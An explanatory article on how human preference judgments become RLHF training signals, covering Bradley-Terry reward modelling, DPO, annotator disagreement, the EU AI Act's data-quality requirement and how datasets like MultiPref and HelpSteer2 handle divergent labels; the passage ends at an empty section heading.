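# When Human Preference Data Has No Single Correct Label

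## What is preference data and how is it turned into a training signal?

Preference data is a collection of judgments about which of two responses to the same request is better. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude gather these judgments from people, and increasingly from other AI models, and use them to adjust how the assistant answers, including the length and tone of its replies and when it declines to help. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People who judge the same pair of responses often disagree, and many pairs have no correct answer that could settle the disagreement. How these disagreements affect the finished assistant depends on how developers turn the judgments into numbers.

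Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People and AI models also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives as a core reason the method works.

### How annotators produce labels

A person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two model responses and picks one. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on a separate task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers did not define "helpful" or "harmless"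 and mostly let the workers interpret the words themselves.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT models and asked them to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, all from the same person. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what each prompt's author wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor's reading could differ from the user's real intention.

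Many interfaces record how strongly the annotator prefers one response. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Most developers then discard the strength and keep only a bare preference label, which records that one annotator, or a group, judged response A better than response B. Meta tried using the strength ratings to train Llama 2, by requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores where the stated preference was stronger, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 after diminishing improvements.

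The number of people who label each comparison varies widely. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one person each, because of cost. A single label cannot show whether people disagree about a pair, and Ouyang and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their work.

Other datasets collect labels from several annotators for each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two of them. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. These annotators scored every response separately from 1 to 5, so the preference is the difference between two scores. The original public releases of both datasets merged the annotators' labels into one, and the standard HelpSteer2 release also left out the samples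 with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual annotations.

A developer who has several votes on a pair can keep only the majority label, treat each vote as its own training example, or record the share of votes as a soft label, a value between 0 and 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists soft labels as an ordinary option. Under the loss function described next, training on individual votes is nearly equivalent to training on soft labels, but training on the majority label is not.

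### The Bradley-Terry model

The labels train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response. No annotator ever supplies the score itself. Developers infer it from the comparisons, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this makes the zero point arbitrary for each prompt. The comparisons alone give no reason to think a response scoring 5 on one prompt is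 better than one scoring 3 on another.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one label, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

which is close to zero when the model gave the annotator's choice a high probability, and large when the model was confident of the opposite. If a share q of the labels on a pair favour A, the average loss on that pair is

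loss = −q ln P(A preferred to B) − (1 − q) ln P(B preferred to A)

Suppose ten people judge a pair and six choose A. The slope of this loss with respect to the score gap works out to P(A preferred to B) − q, so the loss is lowest exactly where the predicted probability equals the observed share. The reward model should predict 60%. Solving the formula for the gap gives

rA − rB = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

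If eight of the ten annotators choose A, the best gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In general, the best gap is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers A.

The same six-to-four split, and so the same score gap of 0.41, can arise in different ways. All ten people may have found the responses nearly equal and chosen almost at random. Six may have firmly preferred A and four firmly preferred B. Or A may have been plainly better, and four people misread the question.

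Suppose the developer takes the majority vote first. Both pairs become "A beats B", with q equal to 1, and the difference between a 60% majority and an 80% majority is lost. The slope is now negative at every gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, and the 60% pair no longer has a minimum at 0.41. In practice, the scores stay finite because other pairs also affect the model and developers commonly go through the data only once.

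If only one annotator labels each pair, the vote on our 60% pair has a 40% chance of favouring B. A reward model can still learn roughly 60%, but only by averaging over many similar pairs.

### A formula for one person, fitted to many

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person has stable values and reports them with some noise. The closer two options are in value, the more often the person picks the one they value less. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the model as the common way to account for noisy or inconsistent feedback. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) traces this family of models to work in mathematical psychology, notably by Luce, on individual choices. Reward modelling routinely applies the formula to choices pooled from many people, without giving the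 model any information about who made each choice.

Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model need not follow it as a group. Suppose two equally large groups of annotators compare three responses, A, B and C. The first group prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Under the model the odds multiply, 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, so this group prefers A to C about 99% of the time. The second group splits 50–50 on every pair. When the votes are pooled, A beats B with 70%, B beats C with 70%, and A beats C with about 74%. But any single set of scores that fits the first two figures predicts about 84% for the third, so a standard reward model cannot match all three, however much data it receives.

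The fitted scores are then a compromise, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the compromise amounts to a particular voting rule.

### From scores to the assistant's behaviour

In the standard pipeline, the assistant first learns to follow instructions from example answers. It then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then scored responses to 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts that had no human labels.

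Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure called KL divergence and β sets how heavily it counts. This problem has an exact solution, and the solution shows what a score gap does:

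new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((rA − rB) / β)

For the earlier pair with 60% support, the reward gap is ln 1.5. Training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 1.5 when β is 1, and by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, when β is 0.1. Real training runs may not reach this ideal solution, but a narrow majority can turn into near-uniform behaviour even when the reward model has learned that majority correctly. An assistant trained on a 60–40 split therefore does not generally give the first kind of answer 60% of the time and the second kind 40% of the time.

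Many developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that the equation above also runs backwards. If the score gap determines how the assistant's odds should change, then the change in the assistant's odds can stand in for the score gap:

rA − rB = β × [ln(new probability of A / old probability of A) − ln(new probability of B / old probability of B)]

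Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the assistant on the preference labels in one stage. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding a dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They found it at least as effective as existing methods, and it is much simpler to run.

DPO handles disagreement in much the same way, though. For the 60% pair, the target is still a gap of 0.41, now expressed through the assistant's own probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that DPO replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit one and provides no theory of whose preferences count.

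### Comparisons with and without an answer key

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 + 26, and two responses differ only in their answers, 43 and 33. If an annotator is asked to choose the more helpful response and picks the one with 33, they have made a mistake that anyone can verify by doing the addition.

In one MultiPref prompt, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response goes through a list of factors, beginning with style, in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that the choice depends on the recipient's taste. Zhang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate disagreement over length. Someone who wants help thinking the purchase through may prefer the first response, while someone who wants a quick reply may prefer the second. The annotator doesn't know which of these people asked, and can't settle the question by calculation.

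Both comparisons enter the training file in the same format, with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the loss function treats them the same way. Even when the question is factual, the label records only which response was preferred. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Both responses may be right, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison.

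### Human preference data in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. For mathematics and code, developers often use rewards from a program that checks whether the final answer matches the known answer or the code runs. For tasks without a definite answer, some developers have an AI model grade responses against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. AI models also supply ordinary preference labels. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of an AI-generated one at less than a cent.

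Laboratories still use human preference data even though it costs more than AI labels. Lambert reports that leading laboratories regard it as a competitive advantage, although the balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is not public. Some research favours having people judge the difficult cases and AI models judge the rest. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. But "noise" may be the wrong word, because the variation in human labels may carry information.

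Lambert also describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Automatic checks can replace human judgment for the sums but not for the necklace, so the comparisons left to people are increasingly the ones for which a correct label is hardest to define.

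## What could "free of errors" mean for a preference label?

A wrong answer to 17 + 26 is clearly an error, but it is much less clear what would count as an error in the necklace comparison. The question now has some legal weight because Article 10(3) of the European Union's AI Act, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Recital 67, which explains the article, extends this requirement to data sets "including the labels", according to the full text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page.

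### What the law requires

The words "to the best extent possible" mean that the duty requires effort rather than perfection. The same sentence ties the requirement to the system's intended purpose, so a flaw that matters in one system may be harmless in another. A summary at the top of the Commission's page omits both qualifiers, but the summary has no legal force. Under Recital 67, the requirement also should not affect privacy-preserving techniques, some of which deliberately add noise to data.

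The duty falls on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. These systems are either AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, or AI for sensitive areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. A general chat assistant isn't high-risk merely because people compared its answers, and the Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. A hiring assistant trained on preference labels would more clearly be high-risk, but even then the duty does not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for products.

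In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) criticised the data quality goals in an earlier draft, which had no "best extent" clause, as unrealistic. They also pointed out that nobody can tell whether a data set is free of errors without a good idea of the ground truth, meaning the correct answers. The new clause addresses the complaint about realism but not the missing ground truth, because a developer can't get as close as possible to correct answers that nobody has defined.

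European standards bodies are supposed to supply such details. Their draft standard on data sets, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure "correctness", representativeness, relevance and completeness, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The drafts are confidential, so what correctness means for a label is not public. Davenport (2025), the working group's convenor, outlined the standard in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. It has a section on annotations, and he named two of its subsections, one on poisoned (deliberately corrupted) annotations and one on removing bias, but neither title mentions disagreement. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) still listed the data standard and its companion on bias as under development. In November, the EU's Ombudswoman,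 Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how such standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

For now, developers have to work out the meaning themselves. Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, and say the Act sets targets but leaves the implementation open. Article 10(2) does usefully require providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A preference label could be supposed to represent at least five things.

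### Five standards for one comparison

Take the necklace pair again, with its long response and its short one. Suppose that 60% of the assistant's users would prefer the long response. Suppose also that the developer's written guidelines tell annotators to choose the shorter response whenever both are accurate. Five annotators judge the pair:

- Anna prefers the long response and picks it.
- Ben prefers the short response and picks it.
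- Carl prefers the long response but clicks on the short one by accident.
- Dina prefers the long response but follows the guidelines and picks the short one.
- Ed skims the prompt, takes it for a request for a detailed buying guide, and picks the long response. Had he read it properly, he would have preferred the short one.

The file now holds two labels for the long response and three for the short one. Which labels are errors depends on the standard.

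| Standard | What makes a label correct | Errors among the five |
|---|---|---|
| True quality score | It picks the response of higher true quality | Ben, Carl and Dina if the long response is better; Anna and Ed if the short one is |
| Majority of a named population | It picks the response that most of the assistant's users prefer | Ben, Carl and Dina |
| The annotator's own preference | It records what this annotator prefers after reading everything properly | Carl, Dina and Ed |
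| Written guidelines | It picks the response that the guidelines favour | Anna and Ed |
| Distribution of views | No label is right or wrong alone; the shares in the data should match the shares among users | None individually, but 40% of the labels favour the long response, against 60% of users |

Each of the five labels is an error under at least one standard, but not under all of them. Even Carl's misclick is correct under the guidelines.

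The result a developer gets from "cleaning" this data depends on the standard. Changing the labels to match the users' majority view makes all five favour the long response, while changing them to match the guidelines makes all five favour the short one. Changing each label to match its annotator's own preference gives three for the long response and two for the short, which happens to match the 60% of users who prefer the long one. That match depends on the annotators sharing the users' tastes, which a small group of contractors may well not do.

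The choice also affects the reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the long response scores 0.41 points below the short one with the uncorrected labels, and 0.41 points above it when the labels are corrected to match the annotators' own preferences.

Article 10(3) also requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have statistical properties appropriate to the people the system is meant for. This requirement fits the distribution standard best. It can conflict with the majority standard, because a developer who overwrites Ben's label to remove an "error" also removes the only sincere record of a view that 40% of users hold.

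### The single ground truth and its critics

Machine learning developers have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label. They ask annotators to label a set of examples, treat the result as a gold standard, and judge its quality by how often the annotators agree. They attribute disagreement to careless annotators or unclear instructions, and remove it by taking a majority vote.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against this view with examples from medical text. They asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, given to patients with severe kidney failure, to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts couldn't tell which of the two the sentence expressed. Annotators all agreed on a sentence that stated plainly that antibiotics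 are the first treatment for typhus, but they split on one that mentioned only that antibiotics were in short supply and that DDT controlled the insects carrying typhus. They disagreed more when the sentence was less clear, and a majority vote would have discarded that information.

Aroyo and Welty also doubted that more detailed guidelines improve labels. One 2002 project required annotators to treat geographic relations as static. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Annotators therefore had to mark her as located in the capital, although on one clear reading she had left it. Such guidelines raise agreement by making annotators choose labels they may not believe.

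They concluded that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely related to consensus. Their examples don't support a claim this broad. The gadolinium sentence is good evidence that some items have no single best label, but the plain typhus sentence seems to have one.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, took a more moderate position, arguing that assuming a single truth makes sense for whether an image contains a bird but often doesn't for whether a comment is toxic. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that arise because an item is ambiguous, because annotators are uncertain or really disagree, or because several answers are correct. The term excludes errors, such as those from slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right. One earlier study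 cited in the paper found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Plank gave no rule for separating errors from variation, and called for theoretical work on what distinguishes an error from a hard case.

Other critics call their position perspectivism. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In weak perspectivism, developers collect labels from many people but may merge them into one, so a weak perspectivist can accept the majority standard. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training or testing, which requires something closer to the distribution standard.

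They argue against relying on the majority partly by citing a study in which 13 radiology experts diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority decision in more than 89% of cases. A majority label can thus be a poor record of what any one expert thinks, but it could still be the better diagnosis. A patient either has the injury or doesn't, so the radiologists' disagreement probably reflects uncertainty about a fact rather than several valid answers. The necklace example involves no such fact, so the case for keeping every view is stronger there.

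### Asking for a rule or asking for an opinion

Developers can influence which standard applies through the question they ask annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one view that the developer has written down. In descriptive labelling, they give their own views, much as in a survey. Which is better depends on the purpose. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

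They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all judged the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the question about criteria with only a short definition. The table gives average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

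| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking the control group about "criteria" was not enough to make its members agree. Without detailed rules, they seem to have fallen back on their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the group that was asked for opinions. The detailed guidelines made annotators consistent, but that doesn't show that the guidelines drew the line in the right place, since the annotators who placed Lewinsky in the capital could have been perfectly consistent too.

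Under prescriptive labelling, a disagreement between annotators means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the developer should fix whichever it is. Under descriptive labelling, the disagreement may be a real difference of view or a mistake, and the developer can't tell which from the agreement score.

Much preference data falls between the two. In Bai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" for themselves, which is close to descriptive labelling, but their labels then trained a reward model as though everyone had applied the same rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that leaving the choice between the two approaches open puts data sets in "an undesirable middle ground", where they neither record a range of views in a usable way nor encode one view consistently.

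Doing descriptive labelling well is expensive. Röttger and colleagues say that getting a representative picture of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and they cite a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people but on only 15 examples. With four annotators per pair, as in MultiPref, and no ties, the share who prefer one response can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so the labels for a single pair cannot show a 60–40 split.

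### Separating a view from a slip

Ben's and Carl's labels look identical in the file, although Ben reported his preference and Carl misreported his. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to write down the difference, which they adapted from the statistics of surveys and psychological tests. They begin with a model that has one truth per item:

label = μj + βj + ρi + σijt

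Here i is the annotator, j is the item, t is the occasion, and μj is the shared truth about the item. The other terms are sources of error. βj is the difficulty of the item, ρi is a lasting tendency of the annotator, such as carelessness or lack of expertise, and σijt is temporary noise, such as brief tiredness. Because real labels are categories rather than numbers, the sum is a value on a hidden scale, and a further formula converts it into the probability of each label.

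They then let the truth itself differ between people:

μij = μj + δij

The new term, δij, is the stable difference between how annotator i interprets item j and how people in general interpret it. An annotator's own truth is μij, and an error is a failure to express it. In the necklace example, Ben's choice belongs in δij and Carl's misclick in σijt. Dina's label is harder to place because it expresses what Dina believed the correct answer to be if Dina took the question to be "which response do the guidelines favour?", but not if the question was which response Dina liked.

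The choice of model changes the error count dramatically. Suppose a large group splits 60–40 on a pair. With one shared truth, at least 40% of the labels are wrong. Now suppose instead that people have their own truths and that each person misclicks 5% of the time. If a share q really prefers the more popular response, then

recorded share = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q)

Setting this to 0.6 gives q ≈ 0.61. Only 5% of the labels are wrong, and the recorded split is almost the real one. The same votes fit both accounts, so we can't tell from the votes alone how many errors the data contains.

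Chew and colleagues therefore used a richer dataset, VariErr, which contains 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators each judged whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their labels. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A label can then be defined as an error either because it departs from the consensus or because the annotator who gave it rejects it on review.

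The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items when errors were defined as departures from the consensus. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers derived ambiguity from the annotation patterns. When errors were instead defined by the annotators' own later judgment, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People tended to stand by their choices on items where others had chosen differently. Differences between annotators explained a great deal of the variation in which labels people later rejected, and differences between items explained almost none.

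Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this data better than a single one, but their third test supports that less clearly than they suggest. They modelled whether one annotator would accept another's label. They had predicted that, if there were individual truths, variation between label writers and between particular pairs of annotators would be much larger than variation between items. The estimates were 0.02 for label writers and 0.23 for pairs, against 0.94 for items. Annotators also varied widely in how strictly they judged (1.16), but being stricter isn't the same as having a different interpretation. All of these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training, rather than a valid point of view.

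The task was also about logic in language, where a shared truth is more plausible than it is for gifts. The framework should carry over to preference labels, but most preference datasets lack the data it needs. If each annotator labels a pair only once, we can't tell from the label alone whether it reflects their view or a mistake.

### Preferred and acceptable

The forced choice adds another difficulty, because different judgments can produce the same preference label. An annotator who picks the long necklace response may think that both responses are fine, that only the long one is, or that both are poor but the long one is slightly better. If both responses are fine, it seems odd to call either choice an error. Plank notes an earlier suggestion that "acceptable" may be a more useful idea than right and wrong where no ground truth exists.

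In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people can accept more than one response. They chose Malaysia because its ethnic, religious and regional diversity makes several valid answers likely. For example, a person might reasonably say the country became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or in 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty Malaysian participants judged AI responses to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants saw the same three responses and marked each one as acceptable or not.

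For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were each accepted by two or more participants. Picking a single winner for these prompts would discard a response that had majority support. Individual participants accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases (70%). For 23 prompts (21.5%), more than one response was accepted unanimously.

The 79% figure is weak evidence of distinct cultural views behind the choices, because it follows almost entirely from how readily people accepted responses. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If every judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, and about 18% would have had two or more with unanimous support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct cultural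 views, but Chua and colleagues present them as illustrations. The sample was also small, and nobody trained a reward model on the results.

The simpler finding, that these participants usually thought more than one answer was acceptable, still matters for preference labels because a forced choice would have hidden it. Chua and colleagues argue that such formats can create the agreement that developers think they are measuring, since a forced choice always produces a winner.

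When annotators are forced to choose between two responses and split evenly, a reward model gives both responses equal scores, whether the annotators found both acceptable or both unacceptable. A developer who wants to know whether both responses are good enough has to ask annotators that separately.

### Does this mean that any label is as good as another?

If the necklace comparison has no correct answer, it might seem that nobody can fault an annotator who clicks at random. Any data set would then meet the requirement to be "free of errors."

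This doesn't follow, because labels can still violate most of the standards. Carl's misclick is an error because it doesn't match Carl's own preference, whatever anyone else thinks of the two responses. Ed misread the prompt and would take the label back. An annotator who clicks at random isn't reporting a preference. Under the majority and guideline standards, some of these labels will match the target by luck, but fewer than if the annotators had been paying attention.

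Factual mistakes are harder to classify. Suppose an annotator adds 17 and 26, gets 33, and prefers the response that agrees. The label accurately records what the annotator preferred at that moment. Under the own-preference standard, it is an error only if the standard refers to what the annotator would stand by after checking, which is why the second look in VariErr is useful. The distribution standard needs a similar condition. If 5% of people would make the same slip, a perfect record of first reactions would include it 5% of the time, and a developer of a maths assistant would not want to preserve that share. If an annotator still insists on 33 after seeing the sum worked out, the developer should rely on the arithmetic and ignore the preference. Developers can check the factual part of a comparison against an answer key and still rely on annotators for matters of taste.

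Even Aroyo and Welty, who rejected the idea of a single truth, screened out bad work. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that workers would not be penalized for getting confusing ones. They then flagged workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures were more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. However, someone who consistently holds a rare opinion could fail the same test, so separating mistakes from minority views takes more evidence than agreement between workers.

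## How often do annotators disagree, and about what?

Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, according to Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the individual labels. The prompts in both datasets come mainly from real conversations between people and AI models.

### What counts as diverging

A pair has diverging preferences if annotators picked opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Suppose four people compare responses A and B in MultiPref:

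- Two significantly prefer A, one calls a tie and one slightly prefers B. The pair counts as diverging.
- Two slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B. The pair doesn't count, because nobody has more than a slight preference.
- Three significantly prefer A and one calls a tie. The pair doesn't count, because nobody picked B.

Ties like those in the first and third cases are common. *ResponseRank* (2025), which used MultiPref to train reward models, reports that 26% of the dataset's individual labels are ties.

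In HelpSteer2, a preference is the difference between two scores. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as slight and a difference of two or more points as significant.

They also counted the pairs on which one person significantly preferred A and another significantly preferred B. These make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, even though HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs overall. This comparison is shaky, because a two-point gap between separate HelpSteer2 scores may not match what a MultiPref annotator means by "significantly better".

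How strongly annotators state their preferences may also depend on who manages them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset that used two companies. Annotators managed by Scale AI tended to call one response "better", while those managed by Translated more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, although Translated's annotators may have had easier prompts.

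The share of diverging pairs also rises with the number of annotators. Ignore ties and strength for a moment, and suppose one person in ten would choose B on any given pair. The chance that four annotators include at least one on each side is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ ≈ 34%

If one annotator in ten prefers response B and the rest prefer A, four annotators will disagree on about 34% of pairs. With three annotators the rate is 27%, and with one it is zero. A fairly small minority can therefore produce a rate close to MultiPref's. Some of the gap between MultiPref and HelpSteer2 may exist only because every MultiPref pair had four annotators and most HelpSteer2 pairs had three. The rates would also be the same if everyone preferred A and one click in ten was a mistake.

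### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset to find out what annotators disagreed about. They identified ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. The percentages are shares of diverging pairs, not of all pairs.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Pretending to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
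| Response style | Verbosity | A long or short answer about a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | A numbered list, or a section for each city, on two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | More or less technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
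| Refusals | Safety | Whether to suggest physical punishments for a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Attempting a garbled sum or saying it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

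The percentages add up to about 160 in each dataset because a pair can have several causes. A long, technical answer next to a short, simple one could count under both verbosity and complexity. The refusal rows also seem to overlap, since safety and capabilities are reasons for refusing, while the other two rows describe which kinds of response the annotators were comparing. A single pair could easily appear in one row of each kind.

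Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that annotators favour longer responses on average, but that average includes many people who prefer shorter ones. A developer who corrects for the general bias towards length would still not know which length a particular user wants.

Format, aesthetic taste and complexity are also matters of style, though complexity depends partly on what the reader already knows. For example, one explanation of Schrödinger's cat uses the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. A physics student may find that useful, but the person who wrote the prompt had only overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted to know what it meant.

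Annotators also disagree when prompts are underspecified, because the responses answer different questions. When asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database), one model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both readings are reasonable, and the annotators couldn't ask which one the user meant.

Disagreements over safety appear only in MultiPref, probably because of the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from an Anthropic dataset designed to elicit harmful responses, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators were instructed to flag unsafe content. In MultiPref's largest refusal category, which makes up 20% of its diverging pairs, both responses refused or pushed back, and annotators differed over which did it better.

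The errors in the last row are the AI model's, not the annotator's. For example, one user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator may prefer such a response because they missed the mistake, or because they noticed it and thought the other response was worse. The category includes both cases, although only the first is an annotator's error.

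Three of the researchers then coded 50 new diverging pairs from each dataset to see whether they identified the same causes. Cohen's kappa, an agreement score on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This score counted two coders as agreeing only if they listed exactly the same causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The categories are usable, but trained coders still attributed many of the disagreements to different causes.

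### How datasets lost the disagreement

Most public preference data can't be used to measure how often annotators disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares two well-known datasets. Anthropic's dataset, which Bai and colleagues collected, has 169,352 comparisons, and PRISM, which covers values and controversial topics, has 27,172. Both have one annotator per prompt, so no two people judged the same pair.

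HelpSteer2 did have several annotators, but its makers at NVIDIA designed the process to reduce disagreement (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Three people scored each response, and two more joined them if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The average was 3.41 annotators, so this happened for about one response in five. The team kept only the three annotations that agreed most, and the vendor removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped about 10% of the responses because the remaining scores were still more than two points apart. The standard release leaves out about half of all annotations.

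Early tests suggested that data with low agreement could make it harder for a reward model to learn what deserves a high score. The researchers also recognised that some differences come from individual taste rather than misunderstanding, so they chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise.

HelpSteer3-Preference, with over 40,000 samples, uses much the same filter. Its annotators compare responses directly on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). If five people answer −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the filter keeps the three closest answers, 2, 2 and 3, and discards the other two. The remaining answers unanimously favor response 2, even though the annotators split three to two with strong preferences on both sides.

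If even the closest three answers are more than two points apart, the filter discards the whole sample. Wang, Zeng and colleagues explain that such a gap suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. A developer would want to handle these two problems differently, but the filter discards samples with either one.

### Differences that never reach the labels

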